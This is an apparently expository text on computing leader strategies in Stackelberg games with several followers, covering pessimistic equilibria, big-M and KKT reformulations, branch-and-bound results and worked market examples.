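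$$u^{jk} = \sum_i U^{ijk} x_i, \qquad g_1^{jk}(j') = \sum_i \big(U_1^{ij'k} - U_1^{ijk}\big) x_i, \qquad g_2^{jk}(k') = \sum_i \big(U_2^{ijk'} - U_2^{ijk}\big) x_i.$$

All three are linear in x. Let $y^{jk}$ be 1 if the followers play the pair (j, k) and 0 otherwise. The worst equilibrium solves

$$\min_y \; \sum_{j,k} u^{jk}\, y^{jk}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j,k} y^{jk} = 1, \qquad y^{jk} g_1^{jk}(j') \le 0, \qquad y^{jk} g_2^{jk}(k') \le 0, \qquad y^{jk} \ge 0$$

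for all j, k, j' and k'. If some deviation from (j, k) is profitable, the constraints force $y^{jk}$ to be zero. If none is, they have no effect. Fractional values of y are harmless, because they only average the leader's payoffs at different equilibria, and no average is lower than the smallest of them.

The dual has a variable v for the first constraint and a nonnegative multiplier β for each deviation:

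$$\max_{v,\,\beta \ge 0} \; v \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad v \le u^{jk} + \sum_{j'} \beta_1^{jk}(j')\, g_1^{jk}(j') + \sum_{k'} \beta_2^{jk}(k')\, g_2^{jk}(k') \ \text{ for all } j, k.$$

There is one constraint for each pair of follower actions. If the pair is an equilibrium, no gain from deviating is positive, so the best multipliers are zero and the constraint becomes $v \le u^{jk}$. If the pair is not an equilibrium, at least one gain is positive, and a large enough multiplier on it raises the right-hand side until the constraint no longer restricts v. The largest v is therefore the leader's payoff at the worst equilibrium.

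The single-level problem keeps the constraints of both programs, makes x a variable, and replaces v with the payoff $\sum u^{jk} y^{jk}$, which the leader maximises. She can't drop y and keep only the dual, because some x may leave the followers without a pure equilibrium. At such an x, every pair of follower actions has a profitable deviation, so the multipliers could raise the bound on v in every constraint without limit, and v would be unbounded. In the heads-or-tails game, this would happen at every x.

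### Why the multipliers grow without limit

In the game with tables I and II, the leader wants to play r = ½ − δ for a small δ and get 7.5 − 5δ at (T, R). At (B, L), which would give her 1, each follower then gains only δ by switching, so the constraint for (B, L) is

$$7.5 - 5\delta \;\le\; 1 + \delta\,(\beta_1 + \beta_2), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta_1 + \beta_2 \;\ge\; \frac{6.5 - 5\delta}{\delta}.$$

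The two multipliers must add up to at least 60 for δ = 0.1, 645 for δ = 0.01, and 6,495 for δ = 0.001. No finite multipliers let the leader reach 7.5, which is how the missing maximum appears in the formulation. At the other two non-equilibria, (T, L) and (B, R), one follower gains 1 + r by switching, so a multiplier of 5 is always enough.

Global solvers generally need bounds on the variables, so Coniglio and colleagues cap every multiplier at a constant M. With both multipliers for (B, L) at M, the constraint becomes

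$$7.5 - 5\delta \le 1 + 2M\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{6.5}{2M + 5},$$

and the leader's best payoff is 7.5 − 32.5/(2M + 5).

| M | Smallest δ | r | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5/25 = 0.26 | 0.24 | 7.5 − 1.30 = 6.20 |
| 100 | 6.5/205 ≈ 0.032 | 0.468 | 7.5 − 0.16 = 7.34 |
| 1,000 | 6.5/2,005 ≈ 0.003 | 0.497 | 7.5 − 0.02 = 7.48 |

Increasing M tenfold reduces the loss by a factor of roughly eight to ten. A cap that is too small causes a much larger loss. With M = 4, the constraints for (T, L) and (B, R) rule out every r below ½, and the leader's best payoff falls to 1.

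The cap also makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Each multiplier appears in only one constraint, so it can be set to one of its limits, M if the deviation is profitable and 0 if it isn't. (The proof in the 2020 version mistakenly swaps these two cases.) A binary variable records the choice, and McCormick envelopes represent its products with the leader's probabilities exactly. With two followers and ten actions per player, there are 1,800 deviations, and each needs a binary variable and ten products.

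For any value of M, the leader is guaranteed at least the payoff that this program finds. No multiplier can relax the constraint at an equilibrium, so this payoff is never higher than what she gets in her worst equilibrium. The only error the cap can cause is to exclude good commitments.

### An exact algorithm

*Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids the multipliers. The algorithm guesses which of the followers' action pairs are equilibria, putting these in a set $S^+$ and all other pairs in a set $S^-$. In the region of leader commitments $x$ that produce a given split, the leader's worst payoff is the minimum of a few linear functions, so it can jump only where $x$ passes from one region to another.

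For each split, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It requires every pair in $S^+$ to be an equilibrium. These constraints are linear in x.
2. It requires every pair in $S^-$ to have a deviation that gains some follower at least ε. A binary variable for each deviation selects the one that has to be profitable, and a big-M constant switches off the others.
3. It maximises ε. If the largest ε is zero, or no x satisfies the constraints, no commitment produces this split and the algorithm discards it.
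4. Otherwise it maximises the leader's smallest payoff η over the pairs in $S^+$, now allowing ε = 0. This adds the boundary of the region, where a deviation from a pair in $S^-$ may gain exactly nothing.
5. It fixes η at its optimal value and maximises ε again.

The highest η over all splits is the supremum. If the second maximisation, of ε, gives a positive number, the leader can play the x it found and get η. If it gives zero, x lies on the boundary, where some pair in $S^-$ may have become an equilibrium. The pseudocode in the 2018 preprint by Coniglio and colleagues reverses this test, but the preprint's text and the 2020 version are correct. When two splits tie for the highest η, it is best to keep the one with the larger ε, since the algorithm can otherwise miss a strategy that attains the supremum.

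There are 16 ways to split the four pairs in the game with tables I and II. Since (T, R) is always an equilibrium and (T, L) and (B, R) never are, only two splits pass step 3:

| Equilibria | Possible r | Largest ε in step 3 | Highest η | ε in step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, R) | below ½ | ½, at r = 0 | 7.5, at r = ½ | 0 |
| (T, R) and (B, L) | ½ to 1 | 2, at r = 1 | 1 | 2 |

The supremum is 7.5, and the zero in the last column shows that r = ½ does not attain it.

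In another of their examples, the leader does have a best strategy. One pair is an equilibrium at every r and gives her (1 + r)/6, and a second pair is an equilibrium only at r = ½. The best split contains only the first pair and gives η = 1/3 with ε = ¼ at r = 1, so she can play r = 1.

Step 4 can give a wrong answer if a follower has two identical actions. Switching between them always gains zero, which satisfies the constraint when ε = 0. If follower 1 had a second copy of B in the game above, the program could treat (B, L) as a non-equilibrium at every r and would report 10 instead of 7.5. The 2020 version therefore leaves out deviations whose gain is zero for every leader action.

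### Recovering a strategy the leader can play

When no strategy attains the supremum s, the leader chooses a loss α that she is willing to accept. The algorithm returns to the best split, requires a payoff of at least s − α at every pair in $S^+$, and maximises ε once more. In the running example this means

$$\max_{r,\,\varepsilon} \; \varepsilon \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad 5 + 5r \ge 7.5 - \alpha, \qquad \tfrac12 - r \ge \varepsilon.$$

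The solution is r = ½ − α/5 with ε = α/5. For α = 0.1 the leader plays r = 0.48 and gets 7.4, and each follower would gain 0.02 by leaving (B, L). For α = 0.5 she plays r = 0.4 and gets 7, and the gain rises to 0.1.

Maximising ε therefore moves x off the boundary and also makes the unwanted equilibria as clearly unprofitable as the accepted loss allows. If the leader's estimates of the followers' payoffs could be off by a few hundredths, r = 0.48 offers little protection and r = 0.4 is safer. A cap M on the multipliers has a similar effect, but the leader can't tell from M in advance how much payoff she gives up.

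### A flaw in the boundary step

Step 4 can overstate the supremum even without identical actions. The proof by Coniglio and colleagues assumes that one can add the boundary for each pair in $S^-$ separately. However, the separate boundaries may meet at a point that no commitment in the region approaches.

The following game shows this. Follower 1 chooses the row and follower 2 the column, and each cell gives the followers' expected payoffs when the leader plays her second action with probability r. The leader gets 10r at (B, R) and 0 everywhere else.

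| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | r, ½ | 1, r | 0, 0 |
| **B** | ¼, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pair (B, R) is an equilibrium for every r. The pair (T, L) is also an equilibrium when r is between ¼ and ½, and (T, C) is one when r is at least ½. The leader's worst payoff is therefore 10r when r is below ¼ and 0 otherwise, so its supremum is 2.5.

The split in which (B, R) is the only equilibrium passes step 3, because r = 0 produces it. In step 4, (T, L) and (T, C) must each have a deviation that gains at least zero. At r = ½, follower 2 is indifferent between L and C when follower 1 plays T, so switching in either direction gains him exactly zero. Both constraints hold, and the program returns η = 5. But (T, L) is an equilibrium just below ½ and (T, C) is one just above it, so no r near ½ makes (B, R) the only equilibrium.

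A leader who asks for a strategy within 0.1 of the reported 5 gets r = ½ with ε = 0, which should warn her that something is wrong. One repair is to add a second copy of the leader's strategy, x', to step 4. This copy must also satisfy the constraints for $S^+$, and the deviations selected by the binary variables must each be profitable by at least a small positive amount at x'. Every point between x' and x then produces the split, so x is a limit of such commitments. In the example, r = ½ fails this requirement and the program returns 2.5. The positive amount must be small enough not to exclude a region that matters.

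A simpler alternative is to fix ε at a small positive number from the start. The leader loses a little payoff, but the computed strategy always has the stated guarantee. With ε = 0.001, the leader plays r = 0.249 and gets 2.49. The unrepaired algorithm is still useful for comparison because it can overestimate the supremum but not underestimate it.

### Branch and bound

Listing all the splits is practical only for tiny games. Two followers with three actions each have nine pairs and 512 splits, and with ten actions each they have $2^{100}$ splits. Coniglio and colleagues therefore decide the status of a pair only when it matters.

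The search starts from a pair of actions that the followers play in an optimistic solution. One branch assumes that this pair is an equilibrium and adds it to $S^+$, while the other assumes that it isn't and adds it to $S^-$. On each branch, the algorithm maximises the leader's worst payoff over the pairs in $S^+$. This gives an upper bound for the branch, because ignoring the undecided pairs can only raise the payoff. If $S^+$ is still empty, the bound comes from the optimistic problem with the pairs in $S^-$ excluded.

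The algorithm then lists the equilibria at the $x$ it found, leaving out those in $S^-$, and picks the one that is worst for the leader. If that pair is in $S^+$, the branch is finished. If not, the algorithm splits the branch in two, according to whether the new pair is an equilibrium. It always continues with the branch that has the highest bound and drops any branch whose bound is no better than the best finished branch.

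With tables I and II, the search starts from (T, R). The branch in which (T, R) is not an equilibrium is infeasible. The branch in which it is an equilibrium gives r = 1 and a bound of 10, but the worst equilibrium at r = 1 is (B, L), which is undecided. The bound is 1 if (B, L) is an equilibrium and 7.5, at r = ½, if it isn't. In the second case, the worst equilibrium outside $S^-$ is (T, R), which is already decided, so that branch is finished and the algorithm drops the branch with bound 1. It never has to decide whether (T, L) or (B, R) is an equilibrium.

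Undecided pairs make it harder to recover a playable strategy, because when the algorithm moves x away from the boundary, one of them may become an equilibrium and give the leader less than s − α. The algorithm therefore checks the new x in the same way and branches again if necessary.

This version also has the flaw in step 4, because the check leaves out the pairs in $S^-$. The repair with x' works here too. Whichever version the leader uses, she should finish by listing *all* pure equilibria at the strategy she intends to play, which takes a fraction of a second for games of this size.

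### What the experiments show

Coniglio and colleagues tested the methods on games with independent random payoffs between 1 and 100, 30 for each size. They allowed one hour per game on a single 2.3 GHz thread and used Gurobi 7.0.2 for the mixed-integer programs. They gave the reformulation without a cap to BARON 14.3.1, which cannot guarantee an optimal solution when variables are unbounded. For two followers, the preprint reports these average payoffs and times:

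| Actions per player | BARON, no cap | MILP, M = 100 | Branch and bound | MILP time (s) | Branch-and-bound time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 137 | 2 |
| 10 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 2,161 | 7 |
| 14 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 97.9 | 3,585 | 20 |
| 20 | – | 41.5 | 98.6 | 3,600 | 222 |
| 25 | – | 33.0 | 99.0 | 3,600 | 777 |
| 30 | – | 36.1 | 95.5 | 3,600 | 2,687 |

The averages leave out games in which a method found no solution. BARON ran out of memory on games with more than 18 actions. Branch and bound finished on every game with up to 25 actions, on 47% of those with 30 and on 3% of those with 35. It finished on none with 40 or more, and its best payoffs there were about half the upper bound.

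The choice of M mattered less than the size of the game. The capped program's payoffs, averaged over all sizes, were about 61 with M = 10 and about 68 with M = 100 or 1,000. A larger cap excludes fewer commitments, but a very large one can cause numerical problems in the solver. The preprint's text describes M = 10 as the best choice, but its own figures and the 2020 version support M = 100.

Finding both the supremum and a playable strategy took longer than finding the supremum alone, averaging more than 1,000 seconds with 20 actions and more than 3,100 with 25. The accepted loss α hardly affected the time, so there is little reason to choose a large α to save computation.

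With more followers, the limit comes at fewer actions. The next table gives the share of games on which branch and bound finished and the average time in seconds.

| Actions per player | Two followers | Three followers | Four followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% (2) | 100% (17) | 100% (137) |
| 8 | 100% (5) | 100% (126) | 53% (2,953) |
| 10 | 100% (7) | 100% (955) | 13% (3,461) |
| 12 | 100% (15) | 60% (2,784) | 0% (3,600) |
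| 14 | 100% (20) | 0% (3,600) | 0% (3,600) |

The number of combinations of follower actions explains much of this. The largest games on which the algorithm always finished had 625 combinations with two followers, 1,000 with three and 1,296 with four.

Because of the flaw in step 4, some of the reported suprema may be too high, unless the code handled the boundary differently from the published description. The capped program provides a check, since the leader can guarantee the payoffs it finds. With six actions, these payoffs were within 0.2 of those from branch and bound on average, so large errors can't have been common in games that small. With 20 or more actions, the capped program's results were too poor to serve as a check, and the branch-and-bound figures are safest to read as upper bounds.

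The pessimistic leader also does well in games with random payoffs, because with so many independent payoffs, some commitment usually leaves the followers with only equilibria that are good for her. The reported suprema average about 96 out of 100 for games with up to 25 actions. This helps branch and bound finish early, since a bound close to the largest possible payoff is easy to match. In a game where the followers' interests conflict with hers, many more equilibria could be bad for her, and the search might have to decide the status of many more pairs. For such games, the capped program is a reasonable first attempt when each player has up to about ten actions, because any solution it finds is safe against every pure equilibrium.

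## Reformulating games with continuous decisions

When followers choose quantities, prices or flows, and each follower's payoff is concave in his own decision, that decision is a best response if no small feasible change would raise his payoff. Derivatives are enough to check this. The leader can add the condition for every follower to her own problem as a constraint.

### Stacking the followers' optimality conditions

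Suppose that follower f chooses $y_f$ to maximise $u_f(x, y_f, y_{-f})$ subject to constraints $g_{fj}(x, y_f) \le 0$, such as a limit on capacity. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for his problem are

$$\nabla_{y_f} u_f(x, y) = \sum_j \lambda_{fj}\, \nabla_{y_f} g_{fj}(x, y_f), \qquad g_{fj} \le 0, \quad \lambda_{fj} \ge 0, \quad \lambda_{fj}\, g_{fj} = 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_{fj}$ is the rate at which follower f's payoff would rise if constraint j became looser. Under the first equation, the follower can have a marginal gain still available only where a constraint blocks it. The last condition is a complementarity constraint, under which a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint binds.

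A profile y is a Nash equilibrium at x when these conditions hold for all followers at once. For this to be true, $u_f$ must be concave and every $g_{fj}$ convex in $y_f$, since otherwise a point that satisfies the conditions may not be a best response. A constraint qualification must also hold, which guarantees that the multipliers exist. The leader then maximises u(x, y) over x, y and all the multipliers. Hu and Fukushima call this problem by its standard name, a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC).

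### A market with one leader and two followers

The Stackelberg–Nash–Cournot model of Sherali, Soyster and Murphy is the classic case. Let the price be 100 − Q, where $Q = x + y_1 + y_2$ is total output. The leader and follower 1 have unit costs of 10, and follower 2 has a unit cost of 40. Follower 1 maximises $(90 - x - y_1 - y_2)\,y_1$ and follower 2 maximises $(60 - x - y_1 - y_2)\,y_2$. Write $w_f$ for what follower f would lose on one more small unit of output:

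$$w_1 = x + 2y_1 + y_2 - 90, \qquad w_2 = x + y_1 + 2y_2 - 60.$$

The only constraint on each follower is that output can't be negative, and $w_f$ is its multiplier. The KKT conditions therefore reduce to

$$y_f \ge 0, \qquad w_f \ge 0, \qquad y_f\, w_f = 0 \qquad \text{for } f = 1, 2.$$

A follower either stays out or expands until the last unit earns him nothing. With two followers there are four combinations to check:

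| Followers producing | Leader's output x | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Leader's profit | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | below 30 | 40 − x/3 | 10 − x/3 | 40x − x²/3 | approaches 900 |
| only follower 1 | 30 to 90 | 45 − x/2 | 0 | 45x − x²/2 | 1,012.5 at x = 45 |
| only follower 2 | impossible | – | – | – | – |
| neither | 90 or more | 0 | 0 | 90x − x² | 0 at x = 90 |

Follower 2 stops producing once the leader produces 30. The leader's profit is highest when she produces 45. Follower 1 then produces 22.5 and the price is 32.5, which is too low for follower 2 to resume production. If all three firms chose at once, the leader and follower 1 would each produce 30 and earn 900, so committing first raises the leader's profit by 112.5.

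A modeller who omits the complementarity conditions and sets both marginal losses to zero uses the formulas in the first row for every x. The leader's profit then appears to be 40x − x²/3, which peaks at 1,200 when x = 60. But follower 2's output there is 10 − 20 = −10, which in this model means that he buys ten units at the market price and destroys them for a refund of his production cost. With follower 2's output at zero, the leader earns only 900 by producing 60.

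### The same equilibrium as a variational inequality

The followers' conditions also have a form without multipliers. Let F(x, y) collect the negative gradients $-\nabla_{y_f} u_f$ of all followers, and let Y be the set of profiles in which each follower's decision is feasible. Then y is an equilibrium exactly when

$$F(x, y)^\top (z - y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z \in Y.$$

Any y that satisfies this variational inequality is a Nash equilibrium. When z differs from y only in follower f's decision, the inequality implies that f's move from y to z does not raise his payoff to first order, and by concavity it then does not raise his payoff at all. Conversely, adding up the followers' separate equilibrium conditions gives the inequality. In the market, F is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$. At x = 45 it equals (0, 7.5), so the left-hand side is $7.5\, z_2$, which is never negative.

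In this form, strong monotonicity, which guarantees that the followers have only one equilibrium, means that for some μ > 0,

$$\big(F(x, y) - F(x, z)\big)^\top (y - z) \ge \mu\, \lVert y - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{for all } y, z \in Y,$$

and by a result that Hu and Fukushima restate, an equilibrium then exists even if Y is unbounded. Suppose that two profiles in the market differ by a in follower 1's output and by b in follower 2's. The left-hand side is then 2a² + 2ab + 2b², which equals a² + b² + (a + b)². The condition therefore holds with μ = 1, and the followers have one equilibrium for every x. It is a piecewise linear function of x, which the leader could also differentiate away from its kinks.

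Concave payoffs alone don't guarantee that the followers have a unique equilibrium. Suppose two followers each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each loses $(y_1 - y_2)^2$. Each follower's only best response is to match the other's number, so every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium.

The leader can have several optimal strategies even when the followers' equilibrium is unique. *On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis, 2023) studies an authority that sets prices at charging stations used by competing electric taxi fleets. If each fleet must charge a fixed number of vehicles, raising the price at every station by the same effective amount increases the fleet's bill but doesn't change where it charges. An authority that cares only about the distribution of vehicles therefore has infinitely many optimal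 sets of prices.

### When the KKT conditions misrepresent the game

The usual constraint qualification is Slater's condition, which requires some decision that satisfies all of the follower's constraints strictly. In *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games*, Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) prove that the game and its reformulation have the same global optima if the followers' problems are convex and Slater's condition holds at *every* x available to the leader. They also give examples in which these requirements are not all met.

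In a slightly simplified version of one example, each follower chooses numbers a and b to make a as small as possible, subject to a² − b ≤ x and a² + b ≤ 0. When x > 0, he chooses $a = -\sqrt{x/2}$ and b = −x/2, and both multipliers equal $1/(4\sqrt{x/2})$, which is 2.5 at x = 0.02 and 25 at x = 0.0002. At x = 0 his only feasible choice is a = b = 0, and no multipliers satisfy the conditions. A leader who wants the smallest possible x should choose 0, but the reformulation excludes it, although a solver can get close to it.

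Another of their examples shows that the KKT reformulation can miss the leader's best decision. Each follower minimises $x(y_1 + y_2)$ subject to $x y_f^2 \le 0$, and the leader minimises $(x-1)^2 + y_1^2 + y_2^2$. At $x = 1$ both followers must choose 0, so the leader attains her lowest possible value, 0. But the KKT conditions have no solution unless $x = 0$, so a solver applied to the reformulation returns 1 as the best value. For positive $x$, the constraint is equivalent to $y_f = 0$, and writing it that way avoids the problem. KKT multipliers always exist at an optimum when a follower's constraints are linear, so this failure can't occur in models with only linear constraints, like the market above.

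The reformulated problem and the game can have different local optima even when their global optima agree. Suppose each of two followers maximises $y_f$ subject to $y_f \le 1 - x$ and $y_f \le 1 + x$, so he chooses 1 − |x|. The leader minimises $(x-1)^2 + (y_1-1)^2 + (y_2-1)^2$. Her optimum is x = 1/3, with a value of 2/3. At x = 0, where the value is 1, both constraints bind and a follower's multipliers can be any nonnegative pair that adds up to 1. If a local solver reaches this point with multipliers of 0 on the first constraint and 1 on the second, small changes keep the second multiplier positive, so that constraint stays binding and x can only decrease. The solver then reports a local optimum that the game doesn't have. Restarting from the same point with the multipliers swapped lets it move towards 1/3. Chaipunya and colleagues prove that testing the extreme multipliers in this way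 is sufficient if the gradients of the binding constraints satisfy a further regularity condition.

### Why nonlinear solvers struggle

The feasible values of $y_2$ and $w_2$ form an L, because one of them must be zero and the other can be any nonnegative number. Most nonlinear solvers take steps based on a linear approximation of the constraints, but an L has no good linear approximation at its corner. The derivative of the product $y_2 w_2$ is zero there, so the approximation omits the constraint on the product and allows steps that make both quantities positive.

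On the arms of the L, the problem is instead that the constraints are redundant. At $y_2 = 0$ and $w_2 = 7.5$, the linear approximation of $y_2 w_2 = 0$ is $y_2 = 0$, which already follows from the other constraints on that arm. The solver's own multipliers for the overlapping constraints are then not unique, because it can increase one and offset the change with another, and in practice they may grow very large. Convergence theory for these solvers usually requires that some small step make all binding inequalities strict. No such step exists here, since the product of two nonnegative numbers can't be negative.

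The leader's optimum can lie exactly at the corner even in ordinary cases. If follower 2's unit cost were 30 instead of 40, for example, the leader would produce 50, just enough to bring the price down to 30 and keep follower 2 out.

A common remedy is to relax the constraint to $y_f w_f \le t$ and solve a sequence of problems with smaller and smaller t, starting each from the previous solution. With t = 3, for example, a follower who produces 30 units may be losing up to 0.1 on his last unit. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty $\rho \sum_f y_f w_f$ from the leader's payoff. If ρ is too small, the leader gains by violating the conditions, and if it is very large, the problem becomes numerically difficult. Both methods are fast on large models, but with a local solver the solution is not guaranteed to be globally optimal.

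Branching enforces the condition that each product $y_f w_f$ equals zero. The solver first drops this condition and keeps only $y_f \ge 0$ and $w_f \ge 0$. If some product is positive at the solution, the solver creates two subproblems, one with $y_f = 0$ and the other with $w_f = 0$. It continues until no product is positive or the bounds rule out the remaining subproblems. In the market example, it never has to branch. The leader wants her rivals to produce as little as possible, and the conditions $w_f \ge 0$ already set their lowest outputs, so the first relaxation gives x = 45 with both products equal to zero. A state-owned leader that wanted a low price would need the product conditions, because without them the model would let the followers produce so much that they lost money.

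### Binary variables and the danger of a small constant

The binary formulation for finite games carries over. For each follower in the market, a binary variable $s_f$ records whether he stays out:

$$y_f \le M_f\,(1 - s_f), \qquad w_f \le M'_f\, s_f.$$

If the leader's payoff is linear, the problem is then a mixed-integer linear program. In the market, her profit contains products of x and the followers' outputs, so the program is quadratic.

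Valid constants are easy to find here. Follower 1 never produces more than 45, his monopoly output, and the leader never produces more than 90, so $w_2$ is at most 90 + 45 − 60 = 75 when follower 2 stays out. If a modeller used 5 instead, follower 2 could stay out only if x were at most 40, so the program would return x = 40 and a profit of 1,000. The modeller could spot the error because $w_2$ would equal its limit of 5. Modellers usually look for variables at their limits, raise those limits, and solve again, which would give the right answer here.

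Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, show that the routine can also fail without warning. In their example, the leader chooses x between 0 and 2 to maximise x + y. A single follower minimises y subject to y ≥ 0 and x − 0.01y ≤ 1, so the follower's best response is y = 0 when x ≤ 1 and y = 100(x − 1) when x > 1. The leader's optimum is x = 2, which leads to y = 100 and an objective value of 102.

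Whenever y is positive, the multiplier of the follower's second constraint is 100. If the modeller limits the multipliers to 50, the program excludes every solution with a positive y and returns x = 1 and y = 0, worth 1. In the solution their solver found, the multipliers are 1 and 0, well below the limit, so the check does not detect the error. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0001 would raise the true optimum to 10,002, but the program would still return a solution worth 1. Pineda and Morales list many papers on electricity markets and networks that tuned their constants this way. They point out that limits on multipliers are hard to guess, although limits on physical quantities are often known.

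A large enough constant exists under mild conditions. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves this for linear problems in which the leader's and follower's decisions are jointly bounded. But it is hard to verify that a given constant is large enough. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2020) show in *Technical note-There's no free lunch* that, unless P = NP, no efficient test can determine whether a constant preserves every corner of the set of feasible multipliers. Testing whether it preserves every *optimal* multiplier is as hard as solving the original problem.

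They concluded that a correct constant can't be computed efficiently either. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, objects that this doesn't follow, since one might be able to compute a correct constant without being able to check an arbitrary one. His paper gives a polynomial-time method for computing one, so the earlier conclusion was wrong. But according to Ketkov and Prokopyev (2026), in *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs*, the resulting constants are too large to be practical. Very large constants also cause numerical errors. If a solver treats a binary value of 0.000001 as zero and the constant is a million, a quantity that should be zero can be as large as 1.

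Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that checking is no easier once the program has been solved. They take any problem with 0–1 variables $x_i$ in which all zeros is feasible, and turn it into a leader–follower problem. The leader may now choose fractional $x_i$, but the follower sets $y_i$ to the smaller of $x_i/2$ and $1 - x_i$, and the leader must make every $y_i$ zero, which forces each $x_i$ to be 0 or 1. With both constants equal to 1, the leader's only feasible choice in the binary program is all zeros, whatever the original problem was. Deciding whether this answer is optimal therefore means solving a hard 0–1 problem from scratch. The result still holds when the leader's and follower's interests are directly opposed. In general, even approximate optimality can't be guaranteed.

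The safest course is to derive the constants from the economics or physics of the problem, as in the market. Where this is impossible, the modeller can avoid constants by using special ordered sets of type 1 (SOS1), which mixed-integer solvers accept. These are lists of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. If each pair $(y_f, w_f)$ is declared as such a set, the solver branches directly on which of the two is zero. *A Tutorial on Solving Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems using SOS1 Reformulations* (Aussel, Egea and Schmidt, 2025) explains the method for followers with convex costs and linear constraints. If the solver runs out of time, its bound on the optimum is still valid, unlike a bound computed with a constant that is too small.

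### Followers who share a constraint

So far, no follower's decision has limited what another may choose. Now suppose that the leader stays out of the market and both followers ship through one pipeline with a capacity of 35. They would produce 40 and 10 without this limit, but now follower 1 can produce at most $35 - y_2$ and follower 2 at most $35 - y_1$. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, no follower can gain by switching to another decision that is feasible given the others' decisions.

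This game has infinitely many equilibria. When the pipeline is full, one more unit would be worth $55 - y_1$ to follower 1 and $25 - y_2$ to follower 2. Neither follower can produce more, and neither wants to produce less as long as both values are nonnegative. Follower 2's output can therefore be anything from 0 to 25, with follower 1 using the rest of the capacity. Strong monotonicity no longer guarantees a unique equilibrium.

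Modellers usually select the *variational* equilibrium, which solves the variational inequality over the set of jointly feasible profiles. In its KKT conditions, all followers have the same multiplier on the shared constraint. Here $55 - y_1 = 25 - y_2$, so the outputs are 32.5 and 2.5 and the common multiplier is 22.5. The followers would choose the same outputs if the pipeline's owner sold capacity at 22.5 per unit.

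*Computing Algorithm for an Equilibrium of the Generalized Stackelberg Game* (Jo, Yu and Park, 2023) uses the variational equilibrium because it is easier to compute than the general condition, a *quasi*-variational inequality in which the permitted deviations depend on the solution itself. Ease of computation is a weak reason to expect the followers to play this equilibrium. A market for pipeline capacity would be a good reason, but if the pipeline serves whoever books first, follower 2 could end up with 25 units. Total output is 35 in every case, so the choice of equilibrium wouldn't affect a leader who cares only about the price, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator who wants the smaller firm to survive.

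A leader can also keep all the generalized equilibria by giving each follower a separate multiplier. *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games* (2024) stacks the KKT conditions in this way, which gives an optimistic solution.

Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, show that the optimistic problem with shared constraints can be rewritten with a single follower. The leader proposes a profile ŷ of follower decisions. An artificial follower then chooses y to maximise the sum of the payoffs $u_f(x, y_f, \hat y_{-f})$, where each $y_f$ must be feasible against $\hat y_{-f}$ and at least as good for follower f as $\hat y_f$. Each term depends on only one component of y, so the sum is largest when each $y_f$ is a best response to $\hat y_{-f}$. The leader must also ensure that y = ŷ, which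 makes the profile an equilibrium. Any method for problems with one follower can therefore be applied, although Aussel and colleagues have not yet tested how fast this approach is.

The pessimistic problem is harder than the optimistic one. When all payoffs and constraints are linear and the followers interact only through the constraints, the optimistic problem is NP-complete and the pessimistic one is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even with two followers. The proof uses shared constraints to force continuous variables to be whole numbers. Follower 1 chooses y between 0 and 1, and follower 2 chooses the largest v that exceeds neither y nor 1 − y. Follower 1 has no feasible choice unless v is zero, so an equilibrium exists only if y is 0 or 1. The example also shows that, with shared constraints, some x may have no equilibrium. A pessimistic leader has to exclude such x explicitly, because a guarantee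 over all equilibria holds trivially when there are none.

Penalties can also fail here. In an example that Aussel and colleagues obtained with GPT, the leader must satisfy a constraint at every equilibrium, and her lowest possible cost is 1. If a penalty for violations replaces the constraint, she can bring her total cost as close to 0 as she likes, however high the penalty rate. The worst equilibrium disappears when one of her variables takes any positive value, so she can make the remaining violation arbitrarily small without removing it.

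### Followers with integer decisions

The KKT conditions test only small changes, so they can't identify a best response among whole numbers. In the market without the pipeline, suppose that follower 1 can only run plants of exactly 30 units each. If the leader produces between 30 and 60, follower 1 runs one plant and follower 2 stays out. At 60, follower 1 is indifferent between running the plant and staying out, and above 60 the plant would lose money, so he stays out too.

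| How the leader models follower 1 | Her output | Profit she expects | Profit she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT conditions, any output allowed | 45 | 1,012.5 | 675 |
| KKT conditions, plus whole plants only | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| True best responses | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Adding the whole-number restriction to the KKT conditions doesn't fix the problem, because it keeps only those x at which the continuous best response is a whole number of plants. This excludes the leader's best option, which is to drive follower 1 out. She gets 1,800 from this only if he leaves when indifferent, but by producing 60.1 she gets 1,797 even if he would stay when indifferent.

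A correct model compares each follower's payoff with what he would get from every whole-number alternative, as in finite games with pure strategies. With many integer variables, there are too many alternatives to list, so a solver can start with a few, compute each follower's true best response at the solution it finds, and add the comparisons that the solution violates. For a single follower, *A Dantzig-Wolfe Single-Level Reformulation for Mixed-Integer Linear Bilevel Optimization* instead proposes a Dantzig–Wolfe reformulation, which describes a set of integer solutions through weighted combinations of its extreme points. This restores the linear structure that optimality conditions need.

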